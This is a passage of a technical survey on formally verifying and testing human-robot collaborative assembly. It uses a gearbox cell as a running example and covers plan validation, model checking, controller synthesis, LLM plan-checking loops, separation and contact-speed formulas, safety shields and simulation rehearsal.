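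Pre_a ∩ (Add_b ∪ Del_b) = ∅, Pre_b ∩ (Add_a ∪ Del_a) = ∅, and Add_a ∩ Del_b = Add_b ∩ Del_a = ∅,

where Pre stands for the facts that an event's conditions mention. In other words, neither event may change a fact that the other one reads, and one may not add what the other deletes. Similar conditions apply to numbers. The test is deliberately strict and rejects some harmless pairs, which keeps it quick to compute. Fox and Long also argue that no system carrying out a plan can guarantee that two separate actions happen at exactly the same time.

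The same test rejects a plan in which the arm starts lowering at the exact moment when the wiping ends, so the repaired plan leaves a gap:

```
1.0: (wipe-fixture worker fixture) [2.0]
3.5: (lower-housing arm housing fixture) [4.0]
```

The housing now arrives at 7.5 s instead of 5 s. The half-second gap is there for the worker, since the validator would also have accepted a gap just above its numerical tolerance.

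Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. Fox and Long note that planning with numeric quantities is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can always determine whether a plan exists. Simulating a finished plan is tractable as long as those quantities change in steps, and the 2002 planning competition used this to check about 5,000 plans automatically. A factory can therefore use a planner whose workings nobody understands and still check its plans.

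### Searching every possible order

A validator examines one plan at its stated times. A *model checker* explores every run that a model of the cell allows. It takes its rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The fixture rule becomes

A G ¬(lowering ∧ hand_in_fixture),

where A means "on every possible run" and G means "at every moment". The assembly rule from the first section, that the cover goes on after the shafts and the seal, becomes A (¬cover W (shaft₁ ∧ shaft₂ ∧ seal)), where W means "until, if that ever happens".

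For the fixture, a small model is enough. The arm is holding the housing, lowering it or finished. The worker has not yet wiped, is wiping or is finished. If the housing can land only in a clean fixture, seven of the nine combinations are reachable. The model checker starts from "holding, not yet wiped" and tries each possible next event:

- the arm starts lowering, which gives "lowering, not yet wiped";
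- the worker then reaches in, which gives "lowering, wiping" and breaks the rule.

That two-step sequence is a *counterexample*, which shows an engineer how the plan can break the rule. Letting the arm start only when no hand is in the fixture does not prevent the same sequence, because the hand arrives later. If the arm waits until the wiping is finished, five states remain reachable and none of them breaks the rule.

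This method also makes the gearbox's 3,168 plans manageable, because many of them pass through the same states. Once the housing is in place, the seal and shafts can be in or out in 8 combinations. After the cover goes on, there are 28 possible combinations of started and tightened bolts. Those 36 states cover every plan. To check the rule about fingers near the nutrunner, the model must also record whether a hand is at the cover and whether the nutrunner is turning, which gives at most 144 states. Each further detail can multiply the number again, so model checkers for realistic cells run out of memory unless someone simplifies the model.

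### When the worker is late

Workers do not start and finish exactly on schedule. Ericsson's *AI planning and verification for Industry 4.0*, a company blog post, works through a warehouse example in which people and robots follow separate timetables from a PDDL planner and do not communicate. One person is due to reach a square at time 140 and put down an object. A robot is due to enter the same square at 160 to collect it. If each step can run up to 10 time units early or late, both can head for the square at 150.

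Ericsson's engineers translated the timetables into *timed game automata*, which are models with clocks and two players. The controller sets when some of the robots move, and the environment determines everything else, including how late the person is. The tool Uppaal-Tiga then searched for a strategy that avoids collisions and deadlocks whatever the environment does. The strategy needed 37 rules for deviations of up to 10 units, 98 for up to 20, and 510 for up to 40. Widening the tolerance also widened the range of possible finishing times, from 230–270 at 20 units to 210–290 at 40.

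These results come from a model, and the post reports no trial with people. But the guarantee holds for every delay in the stated range, which makes it more useful on a shop floor than one that assumes a punctual worker. In the gearbox cell, the winning strategy is to hold the housing up until the wiping has ended, however long that takes, so the software needs a way to observe that the wiping has ended.

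### Hazards the plan did not foresee

Suppose the worker drops the cloth into the fixture and reaches back in while the housing is on its way down. No ordering of the steps prevents that. The rule has to describe a reaction instead:

A G ((lowering ∧ hand_in_fixture) → A X stopped),

where X means "in the next step". The job of reacting belongs to a *safety controller*, software that detects a hazard and puts the machine into a safer mode. Logical tools can check that controller too.

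Askarpour and colleagues, who developed the formal hazard analysis method SAFER-HRC, described a work cell in the temporal logic TRIO. According to Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, each action has a precondition, a safety condition that must hold while it runs, and a result, much like the three kinds of condition in PDDL. The solver Zot looks for executions that violate a safety condition, and the counterexamples help engineers repair the model. The response to a violation is to pause the cell.

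Pausing is safe for the worker with the cloth, but a cell that pauses for everything gets little done. Gleirscher and Calinescu wanted controllers that can choose among several responses and then restart the work. Their test case was a real cell at a British company, where an operator hands parts across a bench to a robot arm, which takes them to a spot welder. In the existing cell, a laser range finder and a light barrier triggered an emergency stop. In the new design, the response depends on the hazard. If the operator enters the fenced area while the machines are active, the welder switches off and the robot continues under speed and separation monitoring. If the operator gets close to the welding spot, the robot also makes a monitored stop.

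### Adding probabilities

Gleirscher and Calinescu compared such designs using *probabilistic model checking*. Their model is a Markov decision process, in which each state has one or more available actions and each action has a given probability of leading to each possible next state. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state. The controller's decisions are part of the policy, so finding a good controller means searching for a good policy.

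In their example, there is a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell despite knowing that the machines are active, a 5% chance that the range finder misses the intrusion, and a 20% chance that an undetected hazard leads to an accident. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one accident per thousand opportunities by this route alone. A model checker adds up the probabilities of all such routes, including those in which the controller detects the hazard but reacts too late.

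*YAP* (2020) introduces a tool of the same name, with the same welding cell as its example. Engineers enter the hazards, sensors and possible responses, and score each response for disruption, nuisance to the operator and effort. An emergency stop, for instance, scores 10 for disruption and 2 for nuisance. YAP turns these entries into a model. PRISM, an established probabilistic model checker, then verifies the model and searches for the policies that best meet a chosen goal.

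Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models with a growing number of hazards. Some of the resulting controllers had a 100% probability of getting from any hazardous state to a safe one without an accident. Controllers chosen to maximise productivity did worse. The 100% figures cover only states in which the controller has already sensed the hazard, so they exclude the 5% of intrusions that the range finder misses. They also occurred mostly where the optimisation effectively let the controller act before the operator did. Gleirscher and Calinescu justify this by noting that a controller is usually much faster than a person. That is true of its computation, but the gearbox arm still needs 0.3 s to brake.

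Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, applied similar methods to a mobile robot that carries parts between a milling machine and a polishing tumbler. When its path brings it too near the operator, it can respond in three ways:

| Response | Delay score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 0 |
| Take a detour | 15 | 1 |
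| Slow down | 13 | 2 |

None of these responses beats another on both delay and risk, so the choice depends on how much delay the factory will accept. Stefanakos and colleagues also let the controller mix responses. For example, stopping 40% of the time and taking a detour otherwise gives an average delay of 17 and an average risk of 0.6. They tried mixes in steps of 20 percentage points and kept those that no other mix beat on both measures.

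The scores don't capture one drawback of mixing, which is that a worker cannot learn what a robot will do if it sometimes stops and sometimes goes around in the same situation. Gleirscher and Calinescu avoided this by considering only policies that always respond to a given state in the same way, which seems the better choice wherever people have to anticipate the robot.

### From a verified model to running code

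A programmer can introduce mistakes when turning a verified controller model into code. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, avoided this by generating the code automatically from the model. They ran the code in a digital twin of the welding cell, using randomised scenarios chosen to cover the model's states, and software checked during each run that the properties proved earlier still held. They report that the controller kept the process largely free of accidents while making it more productive, and that it could resume work by itself after a hazard. These results do not include a real arm or operator because Covid restrictions had limited access to the physical cell.

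The code generator can have faults too. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents a preliminary method for testing the finished code against a reference derived from the model. The test suite is "complete", meaning that code that passes it is provably correct under certain assumptions. A typical assumption for such tests is an upper limit on the number of internal states the code can have. To test the suite itself, the researchers planted errors in the code and checked whether the tests found them.

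### Language models that try again

A language model can write a PDDL plan from a request in ordinary words, but nothing in how it works guarantees that the plan obeys the rules. The common remedy is a loop in which a checker tests the plan, the software returns any error to the model, and the model tries again. For the gearbox, the error might read "lower-housing: fixture not clear at 3.0 s", which is specific enough to suggest the repair.

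The same loop works for code for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that operate clamps, conveyors and fixtures. Such a controller reads its sensors, runs its program from top to bottom, sets its outputs and starts over. Suppose a language model writes two instructions for the fixture's clamp. The first opens the clamp if the sensor detects a hand, and the second closes it if the start button is pressed. The program compiles, but with a hand in the fixture and the button pressed, the second instruction overrides the first and the clamp closes. A model checker with the rule "never close on a hand" would return that pair of inputs, and swapping the two instructions fixes the problem.

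If attempts were independent and 60% of them succeeded, 84% of jobs would have a valid plan after two attempts and about 94% after three. But a model tends to repeat itself. In *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction*, Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2026) stopped after three rounds. They found that continuing for four to six rarely helped, because the model kept proposing choices that the checker had already rejected.

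A loop also needs someone to maintain the rules. If the language model writes both the PDDL domain and the plan, and omits the precondition that the fixture be clear, the validator will approve a plan that could crush a worker's hand, because the plan satisfies the domain as written.

### Asking a second model

A *sound* checker never accepts a plan that breaks the written rules. A second neural network used as a checker can accept a bad plan or reject a good one, so its error rates should be measured.

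Kato and colleagues took measurements in a set-up where a two-armed robot holds an aluminium frame while a worker attaches a bracket and gives corrections such as "a little more to the left". A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, picks a new grasp from a list. Before the robot moves, a second such model checks whether the choice fits the instruction. A third compares images from before and after the movement to assess whether it worked.

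The main comparison used 100 simulated adjustments for each combination of language model and checks. The table gives the share of adjustments the robot carried out correctly.

| Checks in use | o4-mini (April 2025) | GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026), with reasoning | GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99% | 87% |
| Before the movement only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| After the movement only | 61% | 100% | 83% |
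| Both | 72% | 100% | 94% |

With o4-mini, adding both checks made the system much worse. The model that compared images often judged a correct movement to be a failure, so the robot moved again when it should have stayed still. This could be hazardous to a nearby worker who thinks the adjustment is over. The newer model with reasoning had almost no errors left to correct, and its image check did no harm. The rise from 87% to 94% for the fastest setting could be due to chance, given the number of trials.

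In a separate test, each checker had caught all 10 planted errors. This is weak evidence of reliability, since a checker that misses a quarter of all errors would still catch all 10 about one time in eighteen. The image check also did less well on the real robot, where 10 of 15 position adjustments succeeded. Kato and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the arm blocking the camera's view and to changes in lighting.

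The same system also has a more dependable check, which runs before the language model sees any options. A learned model called GraspGen generates 100 possible grasps. Conventional software then removes those that would collide with the bench or nearby objects and keeps only those for which it can compute a collision-free path, leaving about 15 on average. The language model can still pick the wrong grasp, but not one for which the software found no path. For the gearbox planner, too, it makes sense to have a validator or model checker check every rule that someone can write down, and to keep the second model for questions such as whether the planner understood the worker's "a bit higher".

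### Does the model match the cell?

The main objection to all these proofs is that they cover only a model of the cell. In the PDDL model, the worker wipes the fixture for two seconds and then takes the hand away. A real worker may go back for a missed chip, wear a glove that the sensor doesn't recognise, or lean on the fixture while talking to a colleague. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe symbolic reasoning in general as sound but brittle when information is incomplete, as it often is on a shop floor.

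One reply is to include human and sensor errors in the model, as Gleirscher and Calinescu do. The result then depends on probabilities that are often guesses. Stefanakos and colleagues state that they assumed theirs, and suggest that factories could obtain real values by tracking workers' movements with cameras or wearable sensors. In the welding example, if operators enter the active cell 20% of the time instead of 10%, the accident rate by the undetected route doubles, and model checking would not reveal the mistake.

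Ericsson's approach needs no probabilities because it treats the worker as an opponent who may do anything within stated limits. This gives a stronger guarantee, but wider limits require more rules, and the guarantee no longer holds when a worker exceeds the limits. Ericsson's system therefore logs actual delays during execution and may compute a new strategy when the delays grow too large.

Testing can narrow the remaining gap. Complete tests check the model against the code, while simulation and physical trials check it against the cell, as when Webster and colleagues corrected their models until all three of their methods agreed. The assumptions behind a proof are good candidates for testing. For the fixture rule, these tests would include whether the sensor detects a gloved hand, how long the signal takes to reach the arm, and whether workers ever reach in again after wiping.

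The objection also applies more to a pass than to a failure. A plan that passes is only as safe as the model is accurate. But the check that found the hand under the housing used a model with only seven states, which left out friction, gloves and braking distances, and the plan it rejected was still dangerous.

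## Mathematical guarantees for robot motion near people

The logical checks on the order of steps treated stopping as instantaneous. A real arm keeps moving while its controller reacts and its brakes work, and the worker keeps moving too. A guarantee about motion must therefore include distances, speeds and masses, and it takes the form of a theorem. If people move no faster than a stated speed, the sensors err by no more than a stated amount and the arm brakes within a stated time, then the arm will either stop before anyone can touch it or make contact too gently to hurt them. None of these conditions concerns the planner, so the theorem also covers plans that nobody has tried.

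### The protective separation distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must stay at least the protective separation distance, S_p, away from people. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains that this minimum applies to everyone in the shared workspace and to every moving part that could hurt them.

The derivation assumes that a worker starts walking straight at the arm while the arm is moving straight at the worker. Their movements reduce the gap in three ways.

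- The worker keeps walking at speed v_h while the arm reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s), which takes S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s).
- The arm continues at speed v_r until its control reacts, which takes S_r = v_rT_r.
- The arm then brakes. If it slows evenly, its average speed is half of v_r, so it travels S_s = ½v_rT_s.

Sensors add some allowances. A hand can reach a distance C into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and the measured positions of the person and the robot are uncertain by Z_d and Z_r. The full formula is

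S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 m/s as the default for a person's speed when it isn't measured. The table uses this speed for the gearbox arm, with a total of 0.20 m for the intrusion allowance and the position uncertainties. The last column adds an AI person detector that takes 0.3 s to process an image.

| Contribution | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.4 s |
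|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel at 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Arm's travel before braking, at 1.0 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Arm's travel while braking for 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and position uncertainty | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.09 m | 1.87 m |

The worker's own movement makes up more than half of the first total. Every tenth of a second of delay adds 26 cm because the worker and the arm both keep moving. With a required separation of 1.87 m, the worker could hardly stand at the same bench while the arm runs at full speed.

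Faster electronics greatly reduce the required separation distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position. The example assumes a reaction time of 4 ms and a stop within 0.1 s, but it pairs a top speed of 5 m/s with a stopping distance of 5 cm. An arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 0.1 s travels 25 cm, so a cell running at that speed would need about 0.44 m before the same additions.

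The formula, which Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report is now a binding part of ISO 10218-2, also works in reverse. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses it to find the highest speed at which the arm may approach a person at distance S. For an arm with constant deceleration a, and with all the allowances combined in C, the solution is

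v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h.

The gearbox arm decelerates at 3.3 m/s², so it may move at up to 1.0 m/s when the worker is 1.09 m away and up to 0.38 m/s at 0.60 m. It must stand still at 0.36 m. With the slower detector, its limit at 1.09 m would be 0.27 m/s.

Many cells use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the arm stops when the worker enters an inner protective field, runs at full speed when the outer warning field is clear, and changes speed linearly in between. In the gearbox cell, a ramp from standstill at 0.36 m to full speed at 1.09 m allows 0.33 m/s at 0.60 m, slightly below the exact limit. The ramp is safe at every distance in between because the curve of exact limits lies above the straight line joining its ends.

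### How fast the arm may touch a hand

Separation monitoring helps little when the worker's fingers are on the cover that the arm is bolting. Power and force limiting allows contact if the arm moves slowly enough, and Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the maximum speed in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They model the arm as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the skin and flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k.

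1. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. Since momentum is conserved, that speed is m_Rv / (m_R + m_H).
2. By then the masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_Rm_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. The spring has stored this energy. A spring that presses with force F holds F²/2k.
4. Setting F to the permitted force F_max and solving for the speed gives v_max = F_max / √(kμ).

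ISO's derivation assumes that the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any bounce.

Zanella and colleagues and Hartmann and colleagues both report that the 2025 standard kept the contact limits of the 2016 specification. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) takes its values from the standard's final draft. For a hand hit by a blunt object, it uses an effective mass of 0.6 kg and an energy limit of 0.49 J. An energy limit E replaces F_max²/2k, so v_max = √(2E/μ) can be calculated without the stiffness k.

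Suppose the moving parts of the gearbox arm weigh 20 kg and the nutrunner weighs 2 kg. The standard approximates m_R as half the moving mass plus the load, which gives m_R = 12 kg and μ = 0.57 kg. The speed limit is then 1.31 m/s, so the arm could bump a free hand at its full speed of 1.0 m/s and stay within the limit.

A hand resting against the housing cannot recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy body and μ becomes 12 kg. The same 0.49 J then allows a speed of only 0.29 m/s. When clamping is possible, Zanella and colleagues recommend a lower speed, found by also applying the force limits for sustained contact, which are half those for contact shorter than half a second. Halving the force quarters the allowed energy, which lowers the speed limit to 0.14 m/s.

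These figures assume a blunt surface, but gear teeth have edges. For an edge that clamps a hand, Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 0.02 J, taken from laboratory tests of skin damage. The gearbox arm would have to slow to 6 cm/s to meet it.

The inputs are also less exact than the formula. The pain thresholds behind the force limits come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The calculated speed also depends on which values from the tables are used. For an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, Zanella and colleagues use force and pressure limits to get about 2.0 m/s for brief contact with a free hand. The energy limit and hand mass used above would give 1.3 m/s for the same arm.

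### Planning each movement with a way to stop

The separation formula assumes that the arm and the worker head straight for each other. *Reachability analysis* is more precise because it calculates all the places a moving body could occupy by a given time. Fail-safe planning uses these results to check each small piece of a movement before the arm carries it out. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes one version of this method.

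1. The software takes the measured position of each body part and surrounds it with a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. It enlarges the capsule by the measurement error and by the farthest that the part could have moved. At 1.6 m/s, a hand's capsule grows by 16 cm in every direction each tenth of a second.
2. It takes the next piece of the planned movement, which lasts 4 ms.
3. It attaches a braking manoeuvre that starts where this piece ends and brings the arm to a standstill along the same path.
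4. It encloses everything that the arm would sweep through, during both the piece and the braking, in capsules.
5. If no arm capsule overlaps a human capsule at any time before the standstill, the arm carries out the piece. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe, and it only enters segments of movement for which it already has a verified way to stop. The guarantee therefore has no time limit. It doesn't rule out all contact, since a worker can still walk into the stopped arm.

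The check takes the arm's direction into account. If the gearbox arm is moving away from the worker to fetch the cover, the space it sweeps moves away too, and the check can pass at a distance where a fixed 1.09 m zone would stop the arm. Thumm and colleagues report that such methods let an arm keep working with a person only about 20 cm away, as long as sensors track the person continuously.

The sets have to err on the large side, and the check must cover the time between samples. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels 5 cm in 0.05 s, far enough to pass through a finger between two checks that both find clear space. *LARC* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) encloses each robot link in a capsule large enough for a whole interval of motion, and splits the interval in two only if the capsule comes too close to something. On 160 simulated trajectories, this reached the same decisions as a uniformly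 fine division with about a quarter of the evaluations. A separate audit of 158,051 sampled positions found collisions in 21 of the trajectories, and the method certified none of those. It also rejected 27 of the 139 that passed the audit. Some of these 27 may have been safe, although an audit by sampling can miss a collision.

A planner that can use only certified movements will sometimes find none. In simulation, *CSymPlan* (2026) completed 94% of its tasks without a safety violation, and the remaining runs ended in a safe stop. In a set of 30 trials, three failed, causing delays but no safety violations. One failed when an updated map left no safe action, and the other two failed in a narrow passage in a changing maze.

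### A shield around a learned policy

The five steps don't depend on how the planner chose the movement, so engineers can wrap them around a neural network as easily as around a conventional planner. This wrapper is called a *safety shield*. Thumm and Althoff put one around a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy proposes new joint positions for a six-jointed arm on a table five times a second. The shield checks the resulting motion 250 times a second, and each check takes about half a millisecond.

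They trained the policy in simulation with and without the shield, using recorded movements of a person who walks up to the table and works with a wrench. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. Without the shield, it hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, it had no safety-critical collisions. Both versions reached the goal about 65% of the time. In the shielded version, about 10% of episodes ended because the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, and another 25% ran out of time, mostly with the person blocking the way.

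In the second experiment, the person always stood on the shortest path. The unshielded policy hit the person in nearly every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter during the second half, and it never learned to go around them. The shielded policy did learn this. The shield prevented collisions, which end an episode, so the policy had more to learn from.

The recorded person couldn't react to the arm, and the test didn't use a real one. Thumm and colleagues then ran SARA shield on a real arm. The shield allows contact if the arm's energy is low enough. It first determines whether a contact could trap the person. The arm can trap a hand against the bench, for example, only if the hand can reach the bench, the gap between arm and bench can become narrower than the hand, and some part of the arm is moving towards the bench. If any of these conditions fails, the shield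 applies the higher energy limits for a body part that can recoil. For a hand and an edged tool, the limit is then 0.375 J instead of 0.02 J.

In the test on the real arm, a user did assembly-like tasks within its reach. With SARA shield, the arm completed 93.7% of the movement it would have made unhindered in the same time, compared with 55.9% with a shield that always stops the arm before contact. No contact force measured in clamping tests exceeded its limit.

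Some methods called "shields" offer weaker guarantees. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes a safeguard that precomputes reachable sets and replaces an unsafe choice with the nearest safe one. It contrasts this with MoPA-RL, in which a conventional motion planner takes over from the policy to find collision-free movements, but without a hard guarantee. A factory should ask for the theorem and its conditions before relying on a shield.

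### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function steers the arm away from danger continuously, without keeping a braking manoeuvre in reserve. The engineer writes a function h of the state of the cell that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller then has to satisfy

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

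If h is the gap between the arm and a motionless hand, minus 20 cm, and γ = 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1.0 m/s when the gap is 70 cm, 0.5 m/s at 45 cm, and 0.1 m/s at 25 cm. It never gets closer than 20 cm. In every control cycle, a *safety filter* looks for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the inequality, so the arm slows down or swerves only as much as necessary and often doesn't have to stop.

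This guarantee holds only if such a command exists. If the hand moves towards the arm at 1.6 m/s from 70 cm away, the inequality requires the arm to retreat at 0.6 m/s, which it can't do with a wall behind it. A large γ can also require more braking than the arm can deliver. Its brakes can manage the deceleration of up to 2 m/s² needed with γ = 2, but γ = 5 would require 5 m/s² and the arm would overshoot. A fail-safe planner avoids this problem because it finds a way to stop before it starts the movement.

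*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Their function predicts the smallest distance between person and robot during a worst-case stop, accounting for the person's acceleration. Ordinary separation monitoring assumes a constant walking speed, which they say causes unnecessary halts. They tested two versions against a standard industrial module, in simulation and on a real UR10e, and found that the second version adjusts the arm's speed while keeping it close to its planned path.

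Zanella and colleagues describe filters that use barrier functions to enforce the contact speed limit or the equivalent energy limit. They also warn about a related method, the energy tank, which gives the controller a fixed amount of energy to use. This makes the robot *passive*, meaning that it cannot generate unlimited energy, but people often mistake passivity for safety. If the fixed amount is large, a passive robot can still release that energy in one dangerous burst.

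According to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), the main weakness of these formal methods is that they need an explicit physical model and strong assumptions about the system. Fail-safe planning has the same weakness.

### When the assumptions fail

The limit on human speed is a convention. Thumm and Althoff assumed at most 2 m/s and Thumm and colleagues at most 1.6 m/s, though both cite the same standard on approach speeds. For the gearbox cell, the higher figure raises the protective distance from 1.09 m to 1.25 m. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. That shortens the protective distance by 18 cm, but a worker who lunges for a falling part can easily exceed 0.8 m/s.

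Contact limits have a similar gap, because the speed in the formula is the relative speed of the robot arm and the worker's hand. Thumm and colleagues assume that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. A worker who swings a hand at 1.6 m/s into a stationary robot arm exceeds the 1.31 m/s limit, and no controller can prevent that.

Sensing errors and delays have to stay within known bounds. If a camera places a hand 3 cm from its true position, the software can compensate by enlarging the capsule by 3 cm, but if the camera misses the hand, there is no capsule to enlarge. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system and note that laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it. The delay bound has to cover the longest possible delay. If the AI detector normally takes 0.3 s but sometimes needs 0.8 s on a busy computer, the gearbox cell needs another 1.3 m of separation at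 all times.

The braking time must also match the arm's load and posture. If the arm is fully extended with the heavy cover and needs 0.5 s to stop instead of 0.3 s, the protective distance grows from 1.09 m to 1.51 m. Newer methods can allow for some uncertainty. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes 2025 work by Michaux and colleagues, who calculate reachable sets for an arm whose dynamics are only partly known and pair them with a controller that tolerates the uncertainty.

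Stopping may not be safe for a walking robot. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats a stop as safe if the robot can still reach a safe final state without failing on the way. Computing this exactly is impractical for a machine with so many joints, so the proposed monitor learns from examples which states the robot can safely stop from. The monitor is useful, but it needs testing in the same way as a learned detector, and it can't replace the verified stop in the induction proof.

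An error in the payload matters much more when a person's hand is trapped than when it is free. If the arm carries a 10 kg cover that the controller doesn't account for, its effective mass is 22 kg instead of 12 kg. For a free hand, the speed limit falls only from 1.31 to 1.30 m/s, because it depends mostly on the hand's much smaller mass. For a trapped hand, it falls from 0.29 to 0.21 m/s, and an arm that keeps to the old limit delivers almost twice the permitted energy. The common limit of 0.25 m/s is then also too fast. Thumm and colleagues similarly say that the standard's reduced-speed mode exceeds the force limits when the robot is heavy.

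The standard's estimate of the arm's own mass ignores posture, although an outstretched arm and a folded one resist a push differently. Zanella and colleagues show that the estimate is often too cautious, but that in some postures it is too low and permits speeds that are too high.

### What the guarantees cost in cycle time

Thumm and colleagues compared seven methods on the same recordings. Six people each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes beside a stationary robot. The researchers then simulated how much of a pick-and-place movement the robot would have completed under each method. The table shows the results for a robot with a blunt tool, as a share of what it would have completed without any safety method.

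| Method | Movement completed | Proven safe under the stated assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop before contact, as late as possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s within 0.73 m, otherwise full speed | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass, assuming a stationary person | 83.4% | No |
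| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

At these rates, a movement that takes an unprotected robot 10 s would take about two and a half minutes with the fixed zone, 17 s with late stopping and 11 s with SARA shield. The fixed zone is so slow because the tasks kept people close to the robot, as the gearbox job would. It causes much less delay in a cell that people enter twice a shift. The comparison also shows that a method with a proof need not be slow, since two of the three methods without one were slower than both versions of SARA shield.

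Much of the remaining loss comes from not knowing which part of the body the arm might touch, because the arm must then always respect the limit for the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate limits of 0.10 to 0.15 m/s in that case for a Franka Panda, a light research arm, when the controller also uses the standard's fixed estimate of the arm's mass. A system that recognises a less sensitive part, rules out clamping and calculates the mass for each posture could move more than ten times as fast. Doubling the contact area also doubles the permitted speed if pressure is the limiting factor, so a padded cover on the nutrunner may be the cheapest improvement.

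A planner can also account for the speed limits when it chooses a path. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does this when the person's position is uncertain, and *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* recalculates the path as the person moves. In the gearbox cell, a direct 1 m path that passes 0.60 m from the worker takes 2.6 s at the permitted 0.38 m/s, while a 1.6 m detour that stays more than 1.09 m away takes 1.6 s at full speed.

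*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a camera box that records where workers stand over time. Software uses the recordings to propose new zones and compares them with the old ones for cost, cycle time and space. The recordings are a good reason to move the arm's path away from a busy corner, but not to shrink the protective distance, which has to cover where a worker could go, not just where workers usually stand.

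Most of these savings require the system to have more information about the cell. SARA shield, for example, needs a map of every fixed surface against which the arm could trap someone. In the gearbox cell, that map changes during the job, because a hand above the empty fixture has room to recoil but loses that room once the housing is in place. The task planner would have to signal to the shield that the housing has arrived. If the planner wrongly recorded the fixture as still empty, the shield would apply the looser limit to a hand that cannot get away.

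## Simulation tests and benchmarks of AI planners

A safety shield protects the worker but doesn't ensure that the plan will build the gearbox. The planner might send the arm to a shaft beyond its reach, or lower the cover to a height meant for another variant. Either mistake would stop the job without hurting anyone. A PDDL validator would probably miss both, because facts such as "holding" and "clear" don't include heights or distances. A simulator models these, so a factory can test each plan in simulation before running it on the machine.

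### Rehearsing a plan before release

In the gearbox cell, a rehearsal could work like this.

1. The software loads the current state of the cell: the gearbox variant, the position of every part, the arm's joint angles, the tool it carries and the steps already completed.
2. It runs the plan with a simulated worker and a simulated arm, which should use the same control software as the real one.
3. During the run, it checks for collisions and for movements beyond the arm's reach or joint limits.
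4. At the end, it checks that both shafts and the seal are in, the cover is on, all six bolts are tight, and the job took at most two minutes.
5. If every check passes, the software releases the plan. Otherwise it returns the failed step and the reason to the planner.

One run is rarely enough. For example, a plan may pass at 112 s when the simulated worker is punctual, but overrun if the worker needs 10 s longer for the seal and the arm has to wait. The software should repeat the run with different timings. It should also compare the loaded state with the real cell again just before the arm starts, in case someone has swapped the housing.

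### Virtual commissioning and digital twins

Factories have long used simulation for *virtual commissioning*, in which engineers test a machine's control program on a model before starting the real machine. They do this once for a new installation and again after a major change. The survey *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics* (2025) describes production-line simulators as mature for this purpose. Building the models is still laborious. According to *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (2026), from Siemens, the control program and the moving 3D model usually sit in separate tools with incompatible data formats, so someone has to work out, largely by hand, which signal in the program opens which clamp in the model.

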